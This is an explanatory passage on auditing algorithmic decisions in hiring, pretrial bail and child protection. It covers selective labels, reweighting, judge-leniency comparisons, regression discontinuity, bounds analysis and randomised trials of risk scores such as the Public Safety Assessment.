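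Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for ten jobs, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants. For nine of the jobs it recommends 58 people from each group, and for the tenth it recommends 60 white applicants and 30 Black ones. The pooled rates are 58.2% for white applicants and 55.2% for Black applicants, so the Black rate is 95% of the white rate overall but only 50% for the tenth job.

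Opposite biases in different jobs can also cancel out. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) quotes Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, who imagines a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. She says the study found roughly that pattern, but the published figures fit dilution better, since hardly any positions had an adverse impact on white applicants.

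Adverse impact is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the models picked good employees, or whether a model with less adverse impact would have served the employers equally well. They also did not know the race of about 60% of applicants. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had given their race, so they probably missed some positions with adverse impact.

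The law does not consistently require audits that would find the problem. New York City's Local Law 144, which Fortune (2026) describes as the first law aimed directly at algorithmic hiring, provides for bias audits by independent auditors. But in its guidance, the city appears to tell auditors to merge a vendor's data from different positions and even different employers. Bommasani and colleagues also cite research showing that the law has had little effect, partly because employers have discretion over whether it applies to them.

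The study assessed adverse impact job by job, the standard in federal guidelines. A 2025 executive order called liability for adverse impact into question, but its effect on enforcement was still unclear when the study came out. The EU's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk by default and sets compliance requirements for vendors and employers.

### Rejection by every employer

An audit of one employer also can't show what happens to people who apply to several. Among people who applied to four positions screened by pymetrics, 10% got no recommendation. If four unrelated tools had each turned down 42% of applicants, the average in these data, only about 3% would have got none. One reason is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so a bad session can count against them many times. In some cases, different companies also used the same model.

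Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections there were no more concentrated than they would have been if each company had decided independently. Bommasani's team takes this as a sign that reliance on one vendor causes the excess. But the experimenters designed their applicants to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak one might be rejected everywhere even if every employer decided independently. The pymetrics records show that the same people tend to be rejected repeatedly, but not how much of this is due to the shared vendor.

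### The vendor's AI and the employer's criteria

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco, also concerns repeated rejection. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening features from Workday, a maker of HR software, and was rejected every time. He and three other named applicants say that Workday's tools discriminate by age, race, sex or disability. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) sets out what the court has decided.

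In July 2024, the court refused to dismiss the case. It held that the applicants had plausibly alleged that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they said its tools rejected some candidates and recommended others, which is traditionally part of an employer's job. The court contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40. The company that made the spreadsheet isn't responsible in that case, because its product takes no part in the decision.

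In May 2025, the court applied this distinction when it let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide collective action over age discrimination. The collective includes only people whose applications went through Workday AI features that an employer had turned on. It excludes people who were screened only on criteria the employer had chosen, such as a required qualification.

The line resembles the earlier one between the prediction-modeler and the decision-maker, and is just as hard to draw when the two roles mix. With a tool like the one from pymetrics, the employer chooses which employees the model learns from. If those employees are mostly young and the model then favors young applicants, the preference came from the employer, but the vendor's algorithm applied it. In the Workday case, the court has put off the similar question of whether any disparity comes from employers' preferences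 or from Workday's own algorithms.

No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate, and the ruling on agency concerned the applicants' allegations, not proven facts. Dunham goes too far in reporting that the judge has already ruled Workday can be treated as an employer. On 9 March 2027, the court will hear arguments on whether the case can proceed as a full class action.

The case also shows that the records needed for an audit can be hard to get. In May 2026, the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, because the applicants had not shown that Workday controlled the data. In July it confirmed that Workday didn't possess the data either, because each customer's records are in a separate account that Workday can't freely access under its contracts. Workday has tested one of its tools for bias, but the court held that the results are privileged because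 Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicants therefore can't get the kind of records that Bommasani and colleagues used from Workday. An employer can check the decisions for its own positions, but it can't see whether other employers are rejecting the same people.

The pymetrics study was possible because the company shared its data voluntarily, under an agreement that gave it no veto over the research. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

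### What records cannot show

Auditors can sometimes use records to work out what a rule would have decided in cases it never handled. A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results, so Bommasani and colleagues could score 939 applicants with 495 models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of the models. In a more realistic simulation, in which people applied only to jobs related to their earlier applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

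But auditors can't observe what would have happened after a different decision. The records contain no job performance for the people whom employers turned away, so auditors can't tell whether many would have done well or the models were right about most of them. This is known as the selective labels problem. Similarly, Obermeyer and colleagues could show that the cost-based rule passed over sicker patients, but they couldn't tell from comparing scores with illness how much healthier the programme would have made those patients.

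The PROGRESA audit got further because officials had randomly chosen which villages would wait for the money, so households that received it could be compared with similar households that were still waiting. But 14% of the ranked households were not eligible for the programme, and Björkegren and colleagues had to assume that the money would have affected them as it did eligible households with similar characteristics.

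## Estimating the effects of a rule from past decisions

A court considering a new release rule wants to know how many defendants would be arrested again under it. The rule would release some people whom judges have detained, and nobody knows what those people would have done after release. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes data as selectively labeled when people's past decisions determine which outcomes are known. The cases with known outcomes are then not a random sample of all cases.

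To state this exactly, let D be 1 if the judge released a defendant and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the defendant would have a new arrest after release. The court can observe Y only when D is 1. The share of all defendants who would have a new arrest after release is

P(Y = 1) = P(D = 1) × P(Y = 1 given D = 1) + P(D = 0) × P(Y = 1 given D = 0).

The records supply everything on the right-hand side except the last probability, which is as uncertain after a million records of the same kind as after a hundred.

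### Reweighting the known outcomes

One remedy is to use people whom judges released as proxies for similar people whom judges detained. In this invented example, group 1 has no earlier convictions and group 2 has several.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Released | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| New arrests among those released | 8 (10%) | 15 (30%) | 23 (17.7%) |
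| Weight of each person released | 1.25 | 2 | |
| Estimated new arrests if judges released everyone | 10 | 30 | 40 (20%) |

The raw rate of 17.7% underestimates the rate if everyone were released, because the judges released more people from the safer group. Reweighting corrects for this by giving each released person a weight of one divided by their group's release rate. The 80 people released from group 1 each count 1.25 times, so they represent all 100, and the 50 from group 2 each count twice. The estimate rises to 20%.

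The court can evaluate other rules in the same way. Suppose it released everyone in group 1 and 30 people from group 2, chosen by lottery. It would release 130 people, as the judges did, but expect 10 + 9 = 19 new arrests instead of 23.

Both estimates assume that, within each group, the judges' choices had nothing to do with who would have a new arrest. The assumption fails if judges acted on information missing from the records, such as a threat that a defendant made in court. Suppose the people they detained would, if released, have been twice as likely to have a new arrest as the people they released from the same group. Releasing everyone would then lead to a rate of 28.5%, and the lottery rule to an average of 25.5 new arrests, which is worse than the judges' 23. The court's records would be the same whether or not the assumption held, so the court can't use them to test it.

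Reweighting also requires that judges released some people of every kind. If they detained everyone accused of a certain offence, there are no released defendants to reweight for that offence. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when the records include everything relevant. They propose filling some of the gap with extra data based on decisions that experts make consistently. This is reasonable if the experts are right in those cases, but judges could all share the same mistaken belief about an offence.

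### Comparing judges who get similar cases

Some courts assign cases to judges in a way that has little to do with the defendant, for example by who is on duty. Each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants, even in characteristics that the records don't cover. Economists call this quasi-random assignment, and it lets them learn from differences in how lenient judges are.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, 15 of whom are rearrested, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, 12 of whom are rearrested. A researcher can use an algorithm to select the ten people with the highest risk scores among the lenient judge's 90 and count them as detained. If five of those ten were rearrested, the algorithm's decisions would result in 80 releases and 10 rearrests, two fewer than the strict judge's. The researcher knows every outcome in this comparison and doesn't have to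 assume that detained people resemble released ones. But this method only allows the researcher to add detentions to the lenient judge's decisions, not undo them.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares bail judges with a machine learning model, using quasi-random assignment and other methods. In its simulation, which Narayanan discusses, the algorithm could cut either crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Either change would involve releasing some people whom the judges detained, so both figures rely on estimates of what those people would have done.

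Judges might also look worse than they are if they were pursuing a different goal, such as preventing violent crime. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. So the judges were probably not giving up some overall safety to do better on violence or race, though they may have had other aims that nobody measured.

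### Overriding the algorithm

The simulation compares judges alone with an algorithm alone, but courts that adopt risk scores normally leave the decision to a judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether judges improve on the algorithm when they override it. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first places in the United States to introduce a pretrial risk assessment. Misconduct in their study means missing court or being arrested again.

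To find out how the algorithm would have done on its own, they needed to know what the misconduct rate would be if the court released everyone at or below a given risk score. No single judge's record provides that rate, because judges detain some of these defendants. Suppose that judges who release 70% of this group have a misconduct rate of 12% among those they release, and that the rate is 13% for judges who release 80% and 14% for judges who release 90%. A straight line through these points gives an estimate of 15% for the algorithm, which would release 100%. Repeating this for many cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate. At the same release rate, a judge who overrides the algorithm only to be more lenient will match its misconduct rate, while a judge who is worse at telling who is risky will have a higher one.

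On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of all judges made overrides no better than random ones. The remaining tenth outperformed the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues found that these judges' decisions were fairer as well as more accurate.

These results depend on extending the line to people whom even the most lenient judges detain. In the example, the line implies that 24% of them would commit misconduct. If all of them did, the algorithm's true rate would be 22.6% instead of 15%, and the judges would look much better by comparison. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with lines of different shapes, and with a version that stops at the most lenient judge and calculates a range for everyone else.

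Judges elsewhere sometimes override a score on moral grounds rather than because they predict differently, but the law in this city lets bail judges consider a characteristic only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar across defendants of different ages, races and levels of education, and across charges of different severity. The study is therefore good evidence that most of these judges were poor at assessing the risk of misconduct, which was their legal task.

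The skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the records. To see what else the judges might be using, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted their release decisions from the records. The skilled judges did better than the algorithm's imitation of them, which suggests that they used helpful information from outside the records. The less skilled judges did worse than their imitation, so the other information they used mostly made their decisions less consistent.

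Less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they also became much more likely to detain other defendants who were low-risk. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as far more important than the skilled judges did, while the skilled judges put more emphasis on mental health, substance abuse and money. The two groups had similar experience and politics, but the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

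If the city banned overrides, it would probably reduce misconduct on average, but it would lose the benefit of the best judges' overrides. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the right policy on overrides depends on who makes them. This seems to be true outside courts too. They cite one study in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees, and another in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

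### Students on either side of a cutoff

A threshold creates another useful comparison, because people just above and just below it are nearly alike but get different treatment. Economists call this kind of study a regression discontinuity design. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used one to study the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated the probability that each middle school student in Wisconsin would graduate from high school on time.

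The system gave most students' scores a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. It labeled a student high risk if the top of that range was below 0.785, low risk if the bottom was above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. The table shows the resulting cutoffs for a typical student, with graduation rates for students the system scored in eighth grade.

| Label | Predicted probability of graduating on time | Share of students | Share who graduated on time |
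|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Below 0.755 | 11% | Under 70% |
| Moderate risk | 0.755 to 0.815 | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | Above 0.815 | 83% | Nearly 97% |

The labels separated students well, and the scores had an AUC of 0.80. But the state introduced the system to raise graduation rates, and the table can't show whether it did. Fewer students with the high-risk label graduate, but they got the label because they were already less likely to graduate, so their lower graduation rate isn't evidence that the label harms them.

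Perdomo and colleagues therefore compared students within 0.01 of each cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

| Change in label | Students compared | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

Neither result rules out that the labels had no effect. But 4.8 points would be a large benefit, roughly the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. The researchers had data on about 215,000 students, but so few were close enough to a cutoff that the study is too imprecise to distinguish a useful system from a useless one.

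The design also measures only the label's effect on students near the cutoff. Students at much higher risk might have benefited more, or might have needed more help than a school could give. Because the design compares students with two different labels, it would miss any benefit that both groups received, such as from a general effort by the school to reduce dropout.

If the labels did little, it may be because schools didn't know what to do with them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that Wisconsin ran the system from 2012 to 2023 without giving schools prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores or systematically recording how schools responded. Researchers therefore can't tell whether schools ignored the labels or tried to help in ways that didn't work.

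The scores also underestimated the chance of graduating for all students, but more so for white students, and the AUC did not show this. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, white students had scores of about 0.35 and non-white students about 0.6. Both groups would normally be labeled high-risk, but a school that started with the lowest scores would reach the white students first.

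Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have directed help just as well without scoring individual students. Five schools account for a tenth of all dropouts in Wisconsin, and among students at the same school, test scores and other personal characteristics are only weakly related to graduation. They say this conclusion would hold even if individual predictions were highly accurate and schools had effective help to offer. But it assumes that the help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If tutoring worked only for students with poor grades, for example, a school would still need to identify those students. Perdomo and colleagues also caution against applying their conclusion to places with a very different population, such as New York City.

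### What changed when Kentucky issued recommendations

When a government introduces a rule on a particular date, researchers can compare decisions before and after, but something else may have changed at the same time. If the rule applied to only some cases, they can reduce this risk by using the other cases to estimate what would have happened without it.

Kentucky has used pretrial risk scores since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version introduced in March 2011, which had 12 questions and gave each defendant 0 to 24 points. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and having no verified means of support added 1. Judges saw only whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. These defendants made up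 90% of cases, but in the months before the law, judges had released only 32% of them without money bail.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. High-risk defendants got no recommendation before or after the law, so Albright could subtract any change in how judges treated them from the change for everyone else. Albright estimated that the law increased lenient decisions by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright also compared defendants with 13 points, just below the cutoff, to those with 14, before and after the law, and found a similar increase of about 40% for those with 13.

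But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some of them may have ignored before. Albright checked for this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides, so a jump in leniency could come only from judges using the risk levels. From these jumps, Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation itself increased leniency by 30% to 40% for people just below the high-risk cutoff. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges would have learned nothing new about these defendants from a risk level.

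Albright suggests that judges follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. If the defendant then commits a crime, some of the blame falls on the legislature. The evidence fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. The law required judges to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, and some may have complied to avoid the extra work. So a state can't learn from Kentucky whether recommendations would work without that requirement.

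The recommendations had much less effect on how many people left jail. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. This is consistent with Albright, who measured whether judges required money bail, because many of the defendants whom judges excused from bail would probably have paid it and been released anyway.

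The economist Megan Stevenson, who first studied Kentucky's 2011 law, emphasised the difference between what an algorithm could achieve and what happens when judges use it. A simulation that assumed full compliance by judges would have overstated the increase in releases there by a factor of about nine.

Statewide averages are also a poor guide to the law's effect in any one county because, as Narayanan describes, judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did.

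### Ranges instead of single estimates

A court with no quasi-random assignment, cutoff or roll-out to learn from can still calculate how much its conclusions depend on the people whose outcomes it didn't observe. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), by Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, develops methods for this. The analyst assumes a limit on how much outcomes could differ, on average, between people who were and weren't selected but look alike in the records. The methods then give bounds, the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and that limit.

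For the earlier example with 200 defendants, the table gives results under different assumptions about the 70 people whom judges detained. It covers releasing everyone and the rule that releases all of group 1 and 30 people from group 2. The judges' own decisions led to 23 new arrests.

| Risk of detained people compared with released people in the same group | Arrest rate if judges released everyone | New arrests under the lottery rule |
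|---|---|---|
| No detained person would have a new arrest | 11.5% | 12.5 |
| Same risk | 20.0% | 19.0 |
| 1.6 times the risk | 25.1% | 22.9 |
| Twice the risk | 28.5% | 25.5 |
| Every detained person would have a new arrest | 46.5% | 47.5 |

With no assumptions, the rate for releasing everyone could be anywhere from 11.5% to 46.5%, a range too wide to be useful. If the court assumes that detained people are at least as risky as released people but no more than twice as risky, the range shrinks to between 20% and 28.5%. The lottery rule would then lead to between 19 and 25.5 new arrests, so the court can't be sure that the rule does better than the judges. It does better if detained people are less than about 1.6 times as risky as released people.

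That figure gives people something definite to argue about without disputing the arithmetic. A prosecutor who thinks judges are very good at spotting dangerous defendants can reject the rule, while a defence lawyer who thinks judges mostly guess can support it. Rambachan and colleagues want analysts to base the limit on knowledge of the field or on a research design. For example, if the most lenient judge releases many defendants whom other judges would detain, the outcomes of those defendants are evidence of how risky such people are. A limit chosen only because it gives a narrow range would be no better than assuming that release is random.

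More recent work extends these ideas to decisions people make with help from AI. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with clarifying and improving the informal methods analysts use when labels are selective. They also developed efficient ways to estimate the main performance measures and tried them on a real criminal justice system.

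The uncertainty also depends on how far the new rule departs from past practice. Suppose a court keeps the judges' 130 releases, except that it detains ten of those people and releases ten others instead. It already knows the outcomes for the 120 people released under both rules, so even with no assumption about the ten new releases, the number of new arrests can vary by only ten, compared with 35 under the lottery rule. A court that changed its rule in small steps could observe the people it newly released before going further. If it chose them at random from similar defendants, their outcomes would also help predict what would happen if it released the others still in jail.

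## Randomised trials of rules in use

A court can find out how a rule changes its decisions by applying it to randomly chosen cases and comparing them with the rest. The defendants in the two groups are alike on average, even in ways that no one recorded, so the court doesn't have to know everything the judges knew. Few courts would let an algorithm decide alone, so researchers usually let the judge decide every case and randomise whether the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation.

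### The Public Safety Assessment

Two such trials tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool that a US philanthropic foundation developed in 2013 and that dozens of jurisdictions now give to judges. The PSA scores a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, such as earlier felony and violent convictions, and does not use race or gender.

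The PSA's predictive scores mean the same thing everywhere, but each jurisdiction has had its own decision rule, called a Decision Making Framework, for turning them into a recommendation. *Responsible Use of the PSA*, published by APPR, a project that helps courts use the tool, describes the early frameworks as tables that matched each combination of scores and charges to a recommended decision.

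The framework that turns scores into risk levels reflects the jurisdiction's values. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts a defendant with the highest score for missing court at risk level 5, the top level in the table, whatever their score for new crime. A violence flag raises a defendant's risk by one level. A city that cared more about crime than about missed hearings could use the same scores but put many of the defendants who score highest for missing court at a lower level.

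The frameworks in both trials could recommend cash bail. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) instead tells jurisdictions to use a table of release conditions that never includes detention or money. Higher scores lead to closer monitoring, such as more frequent reporting or a curfew, if the jurisdiction has the resources. The trials are therefore better evidence about the older rules than about the ones APPR now recommends.

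### Dane County: a rule harsher than the judge

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing either sets cash bail or releases the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests there. The judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and its recommendation in a random half of the cases.

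The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the advice and 75.5% with it. When the framework recommended cash bail, the advice raised the share of defendants who got it from 43% to 52%. When the framework recommended a signature bond, the share who got cash bail fell from 15% to 11% with the advice. The two changes almost cancelled out, so the advice changed which defendants got cash bail but left the overall share at about 25%.

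To see whether these were better choices, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as correct if it set cash bail for someone who would have gone on to commit a crime after release on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who wouldn't have. They repeated this for violent crime and for missing court. Because of the selective labels problem, nobody can count all the judge's mistakes, but randomisation lets researchers work out how the advice changed the number of mistakes.

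Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 1,000 defendants. Without advice, the judge gives signature bonds to 560 people who commit no new crime and 140 who do. With advice, the numbers are 585 and 135, so the judge makes five fewer mistakes of leniency. Because assignment is random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. With advice, the judge gives signature bonds to 25 more of them, so 25 fewer must get cash bail needlessly. The advice therefore prevents 30 mistakes in all. The drop of 25 is the same however many such people each group has. If each has 600, needless bail orders fall from 40 to 15, and if each has 800, they fall from 240 to 215.

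In symbols, true negatives plus false positives come to the same total in both groups, so

change in false positives = −(change in true negatives),

and the researchers can observe the true negatives. This works only if the advice affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. It would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and this changed how they behaved.

In the trial, the advice made no statistically significant difference to the judge's error rate for crime, violent crime or missed hearings. The estimates were fairly precise, though they come from interim data covering about 40% of the cases.

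#### The recommendation without the judge

The framework did not decide any case in the trial by itself, but the researchers knew what it recommended for every defendant. In the cases without advice, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the framework recommended cash bail, and set cash bail for 89 people for whom it recommended a signature bond. The judge and the framework agreed in all the other cases without advice, so only these 284 affect the comparison between them.

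The outcomes are known for the 195 but not for the 89. The most favourable assumption for the framework is that all 89 were harmless, in which case it would have avoided 89 of the judge's mistakes. Even then, it would have made more mistakes than the judge overall unless at least 53 of the 195 (27%) went on to commit a crime. That is very unlikely if only violent crime counts, since only about 5% of all defendants had a new violent offence. About 25% had a new offence of any kind, which is too close to 27% to tell without more detail.

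In the published results, the framework alone would have set cash bail needlessly for more people than the judge did, and for violent crime its total error rate was significantly higher. Ben-Michael and colleagues also varied, from 0.01 to 100, the ratio of how bad a needless bail order is to how bad it is to release someone who commits a violent crime or misses court. The judge did better than the framework at ratios of at least 0.35 for violent crime and at least 1.63 for missing court. At lower ratios, the data didn't show which did better.

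This is evidence against the county's rule more than against the scores. The framework recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge set it for 25%. A county could keep the same scores and recommend bail only for people at higher risk, which would reduce needless bail orders.

The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide each case from the short list of facts about the defendant that goes into the PSA. It was harsher than the judge too, and made more mistakes overall. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models and was not given the full file, so this result is weak evidence of what a newer model could do with that file.

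Finally, they looked for cases where the advice would help. The best simple policy they found was to show the judge the PSA only when the scores for missing court and new crime were both fairly high and there was a violence flag. It would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

### Utah: judges harsher than the rule

Imai and colleagues used a similar design in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. Judges held no hearing at this stage. They read the charges and the arresting officer's sworn statement, searched criminal records online if they wanted to, and saw the PSA in a random half of the cases. The table compares the two trials, where "release" means the judge required no cash bail.

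| | Dane County, no advice | Dane County, advice | Utah, no advice | Utah, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework recommended release | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge chose release | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge and framework agreed | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

The frameworks in Dane County and Utah recommended release about equally often, but the judges in the two places were very different. In both places, the advice increased judges' agreement with the recommendations by about six percentage points. This left the overall use of cash bail unchanged in Dane County but made judges more lenient in Utah.

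Whether that was an improvement depends on how harmful bail is compared with a new arrest. The next table converts the published percentages into outcomes per 1,000 defendants over two years.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 161 | 206 |
| Released, new arrest | 22 | 30 |
| Cash bail, no new arrest | 676 | 623 |
| Cash bail, new arrest | 141 | 141 |

With the advice, judges set cash bail for 53 fewer people, and 8 more people were arrested again after release. A court should therefore want the advice only if it thinks a bail order does more than about 15% (8/53) as much harm as a new arrest.

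The utilities behind the triage score add two numbers: w, the weight on an arrest after cash bail, and r, the regret about setting bail for someone who would have had no new arrest if released. Imai and colleagues set the opposite regret, about releasing someone who would have had no new arrest with bail, at r × w. By the same reasoning as in Dane County, the advice reduces the first kind of regret in 45 cases and adds the second kind in 53. Arrests after bail are the same in both groups, so the net gain per 1,000 defendants is

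53b − 8 + 45r − 53rw.

The table shows how costly a bail order must be, compared with an arrest after release, for the advice to be worthwhile.

| Regret (r) | Arrests after bail don't count (w = 0) | Arrests after bail count fully (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 17% |
| 1 | Any cost | 30% |

Regret strengthens the case for the advice in the column with w = 0, which corresponds to an ordinary risk score, but weakens it in the other column, because there the court also regrets releasing people whom bail would have kept out of trouble. With the values from the earlier triage example (b = 0.2, w = 1 and r = 0.5), the advice does slightly more harm than good, but without the regret it does slightly more good than harm. Neither result is secure, because chance could easily move these break-even costs by ten percentage points or more.

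Imai and colleagues' own analysis adjusts for the defendants' characteristics and the text of the officers' statements, and also covers missed hearings and violent crime. They too found that a higher cost of bail favours the advice. Adding a little regret widened the range of values for which the advice was clearly better, and adding more had less effect. Unlike in the simple calculation, the range generally widened as they gave more weight to bad outcomes after bail, except for violent crime when they left out regret. A court shouldn't put much trust in the direction of this weight's effect.

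The researchers also searched for the best simple rule under each set of utilities. Under some sets, the best rule used much less cash bail than the judges did, and under others it used more. These results need stronger assumptions than the comparison of judges with and without advice, because the researchers have to estimate what would have happened to people under decisions the judges didn't make. The assumptions are more plausible in Utah than in most courts, since the judges worked from files that the researchers could read.

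### Scores in child protection

Both court trials measured whether judges set bail for the right people, while Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured whether a score made children safer. They worked with a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county investigates about 30% of these reports.

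The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. It relies mostly on the family's earlier contact with child protection and doesn't use the new allegation. For 17 months, teams could see the scores for a random set of households. The trial covered 4,681 children across the two groups. Teams didn't have to look at the scores, but their notes mention the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

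Grimon and Mills then checked statewide hospital records, which don't depend on what the agency noticed or chose to record. Children whose teams could see a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. They also scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than other children.

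The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. They did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them effort in piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, though the trial did not test the tool alone.

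The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. The result for the index was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had specified its six components in advance but not how to combine them. Teams with the tool investigated fewer Black children with low scores, without a detectable increase in harm, but Black children made up only about 4% of the sample.

A second trial supports the finding that scores can help, though staff used them differently. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The study found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Later reports are a weaker measure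 than hospital visits, because a child in foster care may be less likely to be reported whether or not the placement was good for them.

### Why workers ignore scores in the middle

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 team meetings, covering 207 reports, recorded during a trial in Douglas County, also in Colorado. Some teams had access to a similar 1-to-20 score and others didn't. The researchers found only two instances in which workers changed their decision because of a high score.

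Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but treated those in the middle as uninformative. This is often reasonable. A score of 10 means that a child's record is typical of children reported to the agency, so the team has to decide based on the new allegation, as it would without the score. The scale can also mislead. In Grimon and Mills' county, a score of 15 sounds high but meant a 14% chance of foster care, while 20 meant 48%. The screen showed these probabilities, but the workers seem to have discussed only the scores.

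When a score contradicted their own view, workers tended to discount it, saying that the model gave too much weight to a family's past or to particular risk factors and left out context. Eiermann and colleagues found no opposition in principle to using algorithms, but they suggest that this habit limits how much any such tool can change decisions, even where policy requires staff to use it.

That limit applies to decisions that change to match the score. A score can also change what a team talks about, as Grimon and Mills think it did, and no one can tell from a transcript what the team would have decided after a different conversation. The two studies are therefore compatible, although they were done in different counties.

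Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that staff at a child abuse hotline who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced followed its scores less closely than newer colleagues did. In an agency with high staff turnover, decisions could therefore move closer to the scores over time, even if the tool and the policy stay the same. A trial lasting about a year would miss most of that change.

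### What the trials leave open

The difference between Dane County and Utah shows how risky it is to apply one trial's results elsewhere. Judges in both places saw the same three scores, but the Dane County judge was more lenient than the local rule and the Utah judges were much harsher. Grimon and Mills note that an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial evaluated only one judge, so even a judge in a neighbouring courtroom might respond differently. The Utah trial also left out people whose out-of-state records the software couldn't read.

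Advice in one case can also affect decisions in another. Suppose the Dane County judge learned from the PSA that defendants of a certain kind rarely commit new crimes, and then applied this lesson to cases without the advice. Both groups would benefit, and the trial would understate the PSA's usefulness. Both court trials limited their analysis to first arrests, which excludes cases where the judge remembers the same defendant's earlier scores but doesn't prevent this kind of general learning.

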